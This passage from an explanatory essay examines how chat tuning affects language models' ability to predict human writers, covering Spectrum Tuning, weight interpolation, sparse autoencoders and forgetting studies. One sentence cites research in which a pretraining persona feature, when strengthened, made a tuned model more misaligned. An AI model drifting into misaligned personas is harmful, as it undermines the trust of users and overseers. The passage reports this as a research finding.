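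Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or that developers train too much on questions with one right answer or on particular benchmarks. They didn't test these explanations against each other.

Some tasks require a model both to imitate a source and to use a skill. In one, people saw a few numbers from a hidden set and judged whether another number belonged to it. Tuning raised Llama's accuracy at predicting their judgments from 62.5% to 67.5% and lowered its loss from 0.86 to 0.77, perhaps because getting better at finding the pattern also helps a model predict people's answers.

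### One person's survey answers

The results on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, show what kind of damage caused the higher losses. The prompt contained up to 21 answers from one respondent, and the model predicted that person's next answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probabilities a model gave to answers and how often those answers occurred. The table shows the base model's result before the arrow and the chat-tuned model's result after it.

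| Model | Loss per answer | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 → 4.10 | 42.1% → 40.4% | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 → 4.35 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 → 1.76 | 41.6% → 39.4% | 0.012 → 0.024 |

Gemma's loss nearly tripled, yet its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Overconfidence can cause this. Suppose a question has six options and a model's top answer is right 40% of the time. If the model assigns 40% probability to its top answer and 12% to each of the others, its average loss is 1.64 nats. If it assigns 99% to the same answer and 0.2% to each of the others, its average loss is 3.73 nats, even though its accuracy is still 40%. Assigning equal probability to all six options would give a loss of 1.79 nats.

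Llama's results show that the loss is a poor guide to how well a model ranks answers. Its accuracy fell by 2.2 points, more than Gemma's, but its loss rose by only 0.19 nats because it stayed fairly well calibrated. So tuning harmed the rankings modestly, and to a similar degree, in all three models, and it also made two of them extremely overconfident. The free-text tasks have no accuracy scores, so it is harder to say how much overconfidence contributes to the loss there.

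### Whether more examples close the gap

Sorensen and colleagues report only losses averaged over different numbers of examples, even in their appendices, so their results can't show directly whether the chat-tuned models were catching up. But as explained earlier, a one-off change of weights can add only a limited total loss, so adding up the gap over all the examples gives a rough check.

Llama's loss on the World Values Survey rose by 0.19 nats per answer, or about 4 nats over 21 answers. Tuning could cause that by making the respondent about 50 times less likely at the start, which is plausible. In another task, the model was given up to 29 policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use cutlery, and had to predict the next one. Llama's loss rose by 1 nat per question, from 23.8 to 24.8. A single change in the source's starting probability could still explain the total of 29 nats,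 but it would have to make the source about four trillion times less likely.

For Gemma, the loss on the same questions rose from 23.1 to 41.4 nats per question, or about 530 extra nats over 29 questions. A lower starting weight can't reasonably explain that, because it would have to be lower by a factor of 10²³⁰.

Gemma's result doesn't prove that the conditionals changed, though. In the chat format, every example is a separate reply by the Assistant, so the marker that opens each reply may pull the model back toward its usual way of answering, and the examples would have to overcome that pull every time. Plain text avoids these markers, but Gemma did worse with it overall, so the markers can't be the whole problem. Llama gives the cleanest comparison because both versions got the same plain text, and tuning did the least harm there.

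The most useful next step would be to plot each model's loss against the number of examples. Sorensen and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so this wouldn't require starting from scratch.

### Training a model to follow its source

Sorensen and colleagues also developed a remedy, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on many sources instead of on helpful answers. It works as follows:

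1. Choose a source, such as one survey respondent, and put its examples in random order.
2. Put a description of the task in front of them, but leave it out 20% of the time.
3. Have the model predict the sequence, and count the log loss only on the source's outputs. The survey questions and the description don't count. If there is no description, the first output doesn't count either, because the model has nothing to base a prediction on.
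4. Adjust the model to lower this loss, then continue with the next source. The whole training uses 38,800 sequences once each.

Training on the first output in a sequence teaches the model to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, and training on the later outputs teaches it to learn from the examples before them. Training took 16 to 30 hours on four GPUs, depending on the model.

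On data sources absent from the training, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they tied in 28 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. They were the best calibrated of the three versions in nine of 15 cases. For example, Gemma's calibration error on the World Values Survey was 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning.

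Part of the improvement over base models probably comes from learning the format. Given only a description, base models put about half of their probability on text that wasn't a valid answer, and Spectrum Tuning reduced this to less than 10%. The ties on free text better indicate how well the method preserves a base model's ability to predict a source.

The researchers also counted how many different valid outputs each model produced in 100 attempts at 22 simple tasks, such as naming a US state or a prime number. The table gives the averages for the three model families.

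| Prompt | Base | Chat-tuned | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Base models did badly when given only a description because they often didn't produce a valid answer. Three examples fixed most of this problem. Chat-tuned models usually gave valid answers but kept repeating them, and examples helped them much less.

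The type of training data matters as well as the method. Models trained on 3,900 sequences from ordinary capability tasks produced 12.7 different valid outputs from a description, while models trained on the same number of Spectrum Suite sequences produced 21.8.

Spectrum Tuning also works on models that are already chat-tuned. Their average loss started out 162% higher on multiple-choice tasks and 30% higher on free text than that of models that went straight from pretraining to Spectrum Tuning. After Spectrum Tuning, it was only 8% and 5% higher. A chat-tuned model can therefore learn to follow new sources nearly as well as a base model can.

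However, the result isn't a good chat assistant. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models answer users' requests, Gemma scored 5.9 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 53.8 for the ordinary chat-tuned version. The researchers think one model may be able to combine the two abilities, but that developers may need separate models. They tested only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method would work on the largest ones.

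### Chat-tuned models that behave like base models

Users have also found ways to make chat-tuned models continue a text instead of answering it. Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, calls it "base model mode" when models such as Claude go back to writing as a base model would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested this under Janus's supervision by prompting another copy of itself, and posted a comment about the results. Marks and colleagues saw something similar when they left out the chat formatting.

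These cases show that chat tuning doesn't always confine a model to the Assistant's way of writing, but they don't measure how well the model predicts other writers. Janus describes the resemblance to base models as qualitative, and a model can produce text that looks like a forum thread while assigning the wrong probabilities to what forum members write. The Assistant might also be imitating a base model, just as it can imitate a landlord.

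Recognizing authors is closer to a measurement, because a model that names the likely writer of a text reveals some of the weights in its mixture. When Janus gave the base version of GPT-4 a comment by the blogger Gwern, the model assigned his name a probability of about 92%. For a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, it assigned her first name only 6%, but this was about 1,100 times the probability it assigned that name after Gwern's comment. A weaker base model, davinci-002, assigned Gwern's name only about 1% for his own comment.

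This test covers two comments by people who have written a lot online, and it doesn't include the chat-tuned GPT-4. The evidence on the effect of tuning is only anecdotal. One blogger reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B could identify the blog's posts, and that a friend who tried to imitate the blog's style with several models found that using this base model mattered most. Chat models seemed worse at naming the author. The base model may have relied partly on memorized text, since it reproduced a misspelling of the blog's name that had once appeared on the site.

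The same blogger found that chat-tuned models played chess better when they first repeated the text they were given, word for word, and then continued it. This may work because the next move then continues a record of a game, as it would in pretraining, instead of answering a user's question. If so, the chat format was preventing the model from using some of its ability. But the repetition could also help by giving the model more text to work with before it chooses a move. Better chess also doesn't show that a model is better at predicting people, because an accurate model of a weak player has to make that player's mistakes.

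People also tend to share their most striking examples, so it is hard to know how often such tricks fail. A proper test would use a base model, its chat-tuned version, and human texts that neither model has seen. It would measure the chat-tuned model's log loss on the real continuations with and without the trick. If the trick lowered the loss to the base model's level, that would be good evidence that the chat-tuned model can still predict those writers.

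## Whether the lost ability is erased or only unused

If no prompt lowers a chat-tuned model's loss on a writer's text to the base model's level, tuning may have erased the information about that writer, or the network may still contain it without using it in its predictions. The evidence favors the second explanation for much of what the model learned in pretraining, but no good measurement exists of how much further training it takes to restore the predictions.

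### Three grades of loss

The mildest loss is one that a prompt can undo. To show that a prompt can undo it, researchers need to compare the chat-tuned model's log loss on human text, using the best prompt they can find, with the base model's log loss on the same text. If the prompt includes examples, the base model should get them too, because more context usually helps any model.

A loss is more serious if no prompt can undo it but a little training can. To test for this, researchers can give the same training to the tuned model and to a checkpoint from partway through pretraining that predicts the text equally badly. Comparing the retrained model only with its base model isn't enough, because training on a novelist's books would also teach a model that had never known them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the base model has a loss of 2.3 nats per token and the tuned model 2.6, and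 that getting from 2.6 to 2.3 during pretraining took another trillion tokens. If ten million tokens bring the tuned model back to 2.3 but do much less for the early checkpoint, most of the ability must have survived. Testing writers who don't appear in the retraining text would also help, since the model can't have relearned them from it.

In the most severe case, the model has to relearn the ability and needs about as much text to do so as the early checkpoint does. This is hard to prove, because a failed attempt to recover the ability may only have been too short.

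There are examples of fine-tuned models recovering abilities that seemed lost, though not the ability to simulate writers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which a carefully chosen prompt recovered abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. It also cites two studies suggesting that a little retraining can revive forgotten behaviors.

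### Retraining on human text

Li and colleagues tested whether the weights of their chat-tuned models still held the ability to predict text. They trained both the base and the chat-tuned models further on text from the same nine collections they had used for testing, then measured perplexity again. The chat-tuned models still had higher perplexity than the base models, even on the instructions and chats, the text closest to their tuning data. Li and colleagues conclude only that the ability is not trivial to recover.

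Longer retraining might have closed the gap. The paper doesn't give the amount of retraining or the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. If both were small, the models would have changed little, and most of the gap between them would have remained. For example, if the gap started at 0.3 nats per token and halved with every ten million tokens of training, it would be 0.15 nats after ten million tokens, which could look like lasting damage, but less than 0.01 after fifty million.

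After a very long training run, both models would have learned the collection equally well, even if tuning had erased everything the chat-tuned model once knew about it. Equal performance therefore wouldn't show that the knowledge had survived. The most informative result would be a plot of the gap between the two models against the amount of training, with an early pretraining checkpoint for comparison.

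Other retraining results conflict. Spectrum Tuning nearly closed the gap with 38,800 sequences, but a user model trained from a chat-tuned checkpoint stayed far behind one trained from a base model, even after more than 340,000 conversations. How well a model recovers must therefore depend on more than the number of examples, perhaps on their variety or the training settings.

### Scaling back the tuning

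It is also possible to undo part of the tuning without any training. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, used a method called partial adaptation. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat-tuned model's to get the total change that tuning had made, then added only a fraction of this change back to the base model:

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_chat − W_base)

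The mixture is the base model when λ is 0 and the chat-tuned model when λ is 1. İrsoy and colleagues tried nine evenly spaced values of λ on 18 pairs of models. They gave each mixture 21 language tasks, such as classifying texts and extracting answers from them, with examples in the prompt. They also used AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4.

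The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from the chat-tuned model to the mixture that did best on the language tasks.

| Model | Base score | Chat-tuned score | Best mixture's score | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
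| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

The full chat-tuned model was never the best at the language tasks. In 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture beat both the base and the chat-tuned model, though usually by only a few points. The loss in instruction following varied a lot, and a milder reduction often avoided most of it. With λ at 0.625, Llama 3 70B scored 4.9% higher on the language tasks than its chat-tuned version, while its win rate fell by no more than 1% of its original value.

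These results don't show that the chat-tuned weights still contain the lost ability, because the method puts the original weights back in. They do show that one network can both use examples and follow instructions, and that full tuning often goes further than is best for using examples. However, the tasks have right answers, so they don't test whether a model can use examples to adopt a writer's style. Measuring log loss on novels and forum posts at each value of λ would be an easy and useful extension, since it requires no training.

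Partial adaptation may also work less well after heavier training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of three 7B models, one for coding and two for reasoning, with those of the checkpoints they came from. Even a small share of the earlier weights made the coding model and one reasoning model perform worse, while the other reasoning model improved slightly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far apart for averaging to work.

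### What remains inside the network

Many features that a language model develops in pretraining survive chat tuning. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds the model's internal activity from a few at a time. To test a dictionary, they replace the real activity with the rebuilt version and measure how much the model's log loss rises. If a dictionary learned from a base model works equally well in the chat-tuned model, the two models probably represent text in similar ways.

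Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on its chat-tuned version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that one trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the loss on web text in the base model and 0.886 in the chat-tuned model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found good transfer for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B.

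The Gemma 2 comparison is too coarse to settle whether the ability to predict other writers remains after tuning. If those losses are in nats, replacing a model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction more than doubles perplexity in both models, a bigger effect than tuning had on any model in the fiction test. The dictionary could therefore be missing the details that make a model good at predicting a particular novelist.

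*Gemma Scope* (2024) tested dictionaries on replies written by the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat-tuned model. *Gemma Scope* speculates that tuning mostly changes the weights of existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. That would fit with the network keeping its knowledge of other writers. But the test used the Assistant's replies, so it can't show what happens on text by anyone else.

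Features from pretraining can still influence a tuned model's behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary of about 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to study tuned versions. One of these features responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and strengthening or weakening it made the tuned model more or less misaligned. Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The trait directions in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, described earlier, also kept working after every stage of OLMo-3's post-training.

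*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) examined how well three matched pairs of Llama and Gemma models recognize emotions. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched, and tested whether simple classifiers could detect the emotion from each model's internal activity. The scores below are the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect. The base model's score comes before the arrow.

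| Model | Emotional or neutral | Which of eight emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.954 → 0.933 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.988 → 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.989 → 0.987 |

All six models were so good at telling emotional scenes from neutral ones that this test couldn't have detected a modest loss. Base models were slightly better at distinguishing the eight emotions, but the confidence intervals overlap in every pair.

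Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find features from pretraining more easily than features that post-training creates. If so, existing methods would exaggerate how much post-training leaves unchanged.

### Why intact features can still give wrong probabilities

A network can recognize a writer's mood perfectly and still predict the wrong words, because its output also depends on how strongly each feature affects each token. Suppose a feature a is 1 when the writer is angry and 0 when the writer is calm, and a base model chooses between a rude and a polite word using the score s = −2 + 3a. The probability of the rude word is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 12% for a calm writer and 73% for an angry one.

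Suppose tuning then reduces the 3 to a 1 and changes nothing else. For an angry writer, the model now gives the rude word a probability of only 27%. If angry writers actually use it 73% of the time, the average loss on this choice rises from 0.58 to 1.04 nats. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because the polite word now ranks first. A classifier that reads the feature would still identify angry writers perfectly, both before and after tuning.

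The feature would also pass a steering test, in which researchers artificially raise its value and check whether the output changes. Setting it to 5 in the tuned model would make the rude word 95% likely. Steering therefore shows that a feature still affects the output, but not that the effect is the right size for predicting people.

This kind of damage should be fairly easy to repair, because training would only have to restore the link between the feature and the words. So if the features are intact, a little training could plausibly bring back much of what prompting can't.

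### What studies of forgetting measure

Researchers have long known that training a network on a new task can make it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Recent studies of this problem in language models mostly use benchmarks with right answers, and the losses they find are often modest.

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models before and after further training on 12 such benchmarks. They tracked individual questions, because average accuracy can hide forgetting. If a model forgets 15% of the answers and learns another 15%, its average stays the same. They also subtracted the changes expected from lucky guesses. For questions with k options, the share that would go from right to wrong by chance is

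(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

where a is the accuracy before training and a′ the accuracy after it. With four options and an accuracy of 60% both times, this is about 5%. If 15% of the answers went from right to wrong, the corrected figure would be about 10%.

One study found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Models also correctly answered many math questions they had missed before tuning. Some of the forgetting may not be a loss of knowledge. For example, one coding model could answer a question about a US president but added so much code that the scoring program had trouble finding the answer.

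Other studies tried to predict how much a model will forget. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small Qwen chat model on math, chemistry or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities at similar performance on the new task. Under both methods, forgetting closely followed the model's drift from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a toy experiment with an image classifier.

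The toy experiment also suggests why the training method matters less than how far the network drifts from the original. The classifier could answer with any digit that matched the handwritten one in being odd or even, so there were many ways to solve the task. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which solution stayed closest to the original network, and supervised training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

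Chen and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen chat models and found a weaker correlation (0.52) between drift and forgetting. For example, a 1.5B Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions drifted by only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When they trained it on another model's answers to instruction-following prompts, it drifted by 47.8 but lost only 6.2 points.

Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised training. Supervised training on an arithmetic game lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on other tasks by 36.4 points, while reinforcement learning on the same game did not lower it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training on text the model currently produces, since removing the drift penalty made little difference in most cases. This explanation also fits Olmo 3,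 which kept nearly all of its variety when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning preserves a model's ability to simulate other writers. Both start from chat-tuned models, so much of what the training preserves may be the Assistant's own skills. If earlier tuning damaged a model's ability to predict novelists' writing, reinforcement learning that stays close to that model won't repair it.

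### Why benchmarks can miss lost simulation

A benchmark usually records only whether the model chose the right answer, so it misses overconfidence. It can also penalize a model for predicting people well. If most students in a class get a question wrong, a model that accurately predicts their answers will get it wrong too.

Benchmarks rarely test whether a model's predictions reflect that a forum member never uses capital letters, or that a novelist likes long sentences. Low forgetting on benchmarks is therefore good evidence that factual knowledge survives, but weak evidence that the model still assigns the right probabilities to what people write.

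Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, measured prediction more directly. They pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuned them on tasks such as math and coding, and tested them on web text again. Fine-tuning raised perplexity, especially at high learning rates. At a fixed learning rate, perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining. With a high enough learning rate, the models with the most pretraining ended up worse at predicting web text than models with less.

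Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect. Noise doesn't select a character, so tuning could also damage a predictor in ways unrelated to the Assistant. The result also suggests another reason some newer chat-tuned models have lost more ability than older ones. Their base models may have had more pretraining and become easier to disturb, even if post-training didn't get heavier. The controlled experiments used models with at most 90 million parameters, so this is only a possibility for large models. In a separate test, longer pretraining lowered benchmark scores after instruction tuning for a 1B OLMo model but not for the 7B one.

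### Whether acting well has to cost prediction

As an early remedy for forgetting, OpenAI kept training InstructGPT on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Unlike the drift penalty, this directly limits the loss on human documents, so the model is trained to act and predict at the same time.

Li and colleagues think that better methods can reduce the loss but that some trade-off must remain. They reason that a prompt rarely determines how a text should continue, so a base model allows for many continuations and chooses among them at random, one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The model then continues from its own error, which makes further errors more likely.

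Randomness also makes planning less useful. Suppose an answer could end in three ways, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. A model that reliably steers toward the best ending gets 1 point, while one that picks at random averages 0.5. An average can't exceed its largest value, so unpredictable later choices can't raise the expected result. A model that has to write long, coherent answers therefore does better if its future text is predictable. But a good predictor of people has to preserve the real uncertainty about what they will write. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed size must give up some predictive accuracy to act well.

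The argument shows that one set of probabilities can't serve both purposes in the same context. But a model that can tell contexts apart could be predictable when it answers as the Assistant and uncertain when it reads a novel. Li and colleagues' measurements give some support to this, because the chat-tuned models they tested were much more confident when predicting their own text than when predicting human text.

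Any conflict between chatting in one context and simulating writers in another would have to come from the model's limited capacity, and the evidence suggests that the resulting loss of ability can be small. Chat tuning barely raised the perplexity of Mistral-Small-24B and the largest OLMo-2 model on *New Yorker* stories, although OLMo-3-32B, a model of about the same size, did much worse.

Existing models tuned for prediction don't show whether limited capacity causes a trade-off between predicting well and being a good assistant. Centaur shows that post-training can improve predictions of people. Spectrum Tuning produced good predictors that were poor assistants, as we would expect if capacity were the limit, but it doesn't train models to be good assistants. A fairer test would train models of several sizes on both goals at once and compare them with models trained on only one. If limited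 capacity causes the trade-off, combining the goals should reduce performance less as the models grow.

Li and colleagues suggest that a system could instead switch between a predictor and an actor. The tandem method already uses both. A base model proposes a person's next turn and a chat-tuned model chooses among the proposals, which can work better than using either model alone. The method's success shows that current models don't combine the two abilities well, but it doesn't rule out a single model that could.

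Partial adaptation suggests another way to build such a system. A developer could store the base model's weights and the change that tuning made, and apply the change only when the model has to answer as the Assistant. Otherwise, the system would predict exactly as well as the base model. It would need up to twice the memory and a way to choose which version to use when a user asks the Assistant to write as someone else.
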